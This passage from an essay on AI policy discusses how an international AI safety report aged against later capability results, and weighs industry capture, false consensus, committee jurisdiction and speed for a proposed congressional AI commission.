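The edition also became outdated quickly because it covers only evidence published before December 2025. It reported that, if the trend continued, AI would complete software tasks lasting several hours with an 80% success rate by 2027. METR measured about three hours at that success rate in spring 2026. The edition also cited a forecast of a 50% chance that AI would score 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%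 on the benchmark's hardest tier in September 2026. By then the scenario in which progress stalls after 2025 was hard to defend, but the current edition still listed it as plausible.

### Capture, false consensus, rivalry and delay

AI companies have information that an advisory body needs, but they also have a stake in its conclusions. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a commission of AI developers, congressional leaders, former officials, public interest groups and independent experts. The developers would then help design the rules for their own industry. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed the safety report, but they could only comment, and independent writers decided what to change. That arrangement seems better because companies can correct mistakes without controlling the conclusions. But obtaining evidence that a company chooses to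 withhold would still take a subpoena.

Sceptics may suspect a different kind of capture, because Bengio, who has final responsibility for the safety report, also signed the 2023 statement on extinction and supported SB 1047. But Sayash Kapoor helped write the report and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, and both have argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. Their involvement makes the report harder to dismiss as the work of one camp, although neither necessarily agrees with all of it.

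Bengio also introduced the UN panel's report, together with the journalist Maria Ressa, so legislators should not treat the two bodies as entirely independent sources when they agree. Either body could reduce the risk of false consensus by asking every contributor for a few forecasts and publishing the full range, without names if necessary. Readers could then see whether a disagreement was between two large camps or involved one outlier. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys experts this way.

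Baird's commission might assume agreement that the warnings about AI are credible. She argues that once the people building AI warn of catastrophe, "the debate about whether government needs to act should be over". Her four questions for the commission cover the government's role, companies' duties, information sharing and international alliances. Answers to them would help a member who already accepts the warnings, but not one who is still deciding whether to believe them.

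Some members of Congress privately disliked the idea of a select committee because it might take subjects away from existing committees, Solender reported, though most of his sources thought it had wide support. Letting the new panel study AI but not advance its own bills would avoid a fight over jurisdiction, but the panel would then depend on committees that have other priorities. The House tried something similar with a temporary task force of 24 members, who consulted more than 100 experts and others, according to The Hill. All 24 endorsed 14 bills. None reached a vote of the full House in that Congress, and by mid-2025 the task force's recommendations had made no progress in the next one, as Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025) reported.

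The senior committee Democrat who thought Jacob Coxon was wrong about extinction told Solender that "it would be a waste" for staff to spend time learning extensively about AI if a new select committee could do so instead. Congress does divide its work this way, but other committees will still have to write bills on health, defence, energy and employment, and AI now comes up in those too. A member whose staff know nothing about AI would also struggle to notice if the select committee had heard only one side.

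Advisers can work faster than OTA did. Germany's parliament kept its own technology assessment office and had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's release. California's expert group reported nine months after the veto of SB 1047. Baird would give her commission six months to produce a first report. She cites a private task force on intelligence sharing that did this in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Government agencies began to adopt its ideas before the official commission had finished.

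The six months would begin only after Congress had created the commission and appointed its members. In 2023 Lieu sponsored a bill for an expert commission on AI, but the bill "never moved", according to Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force*.
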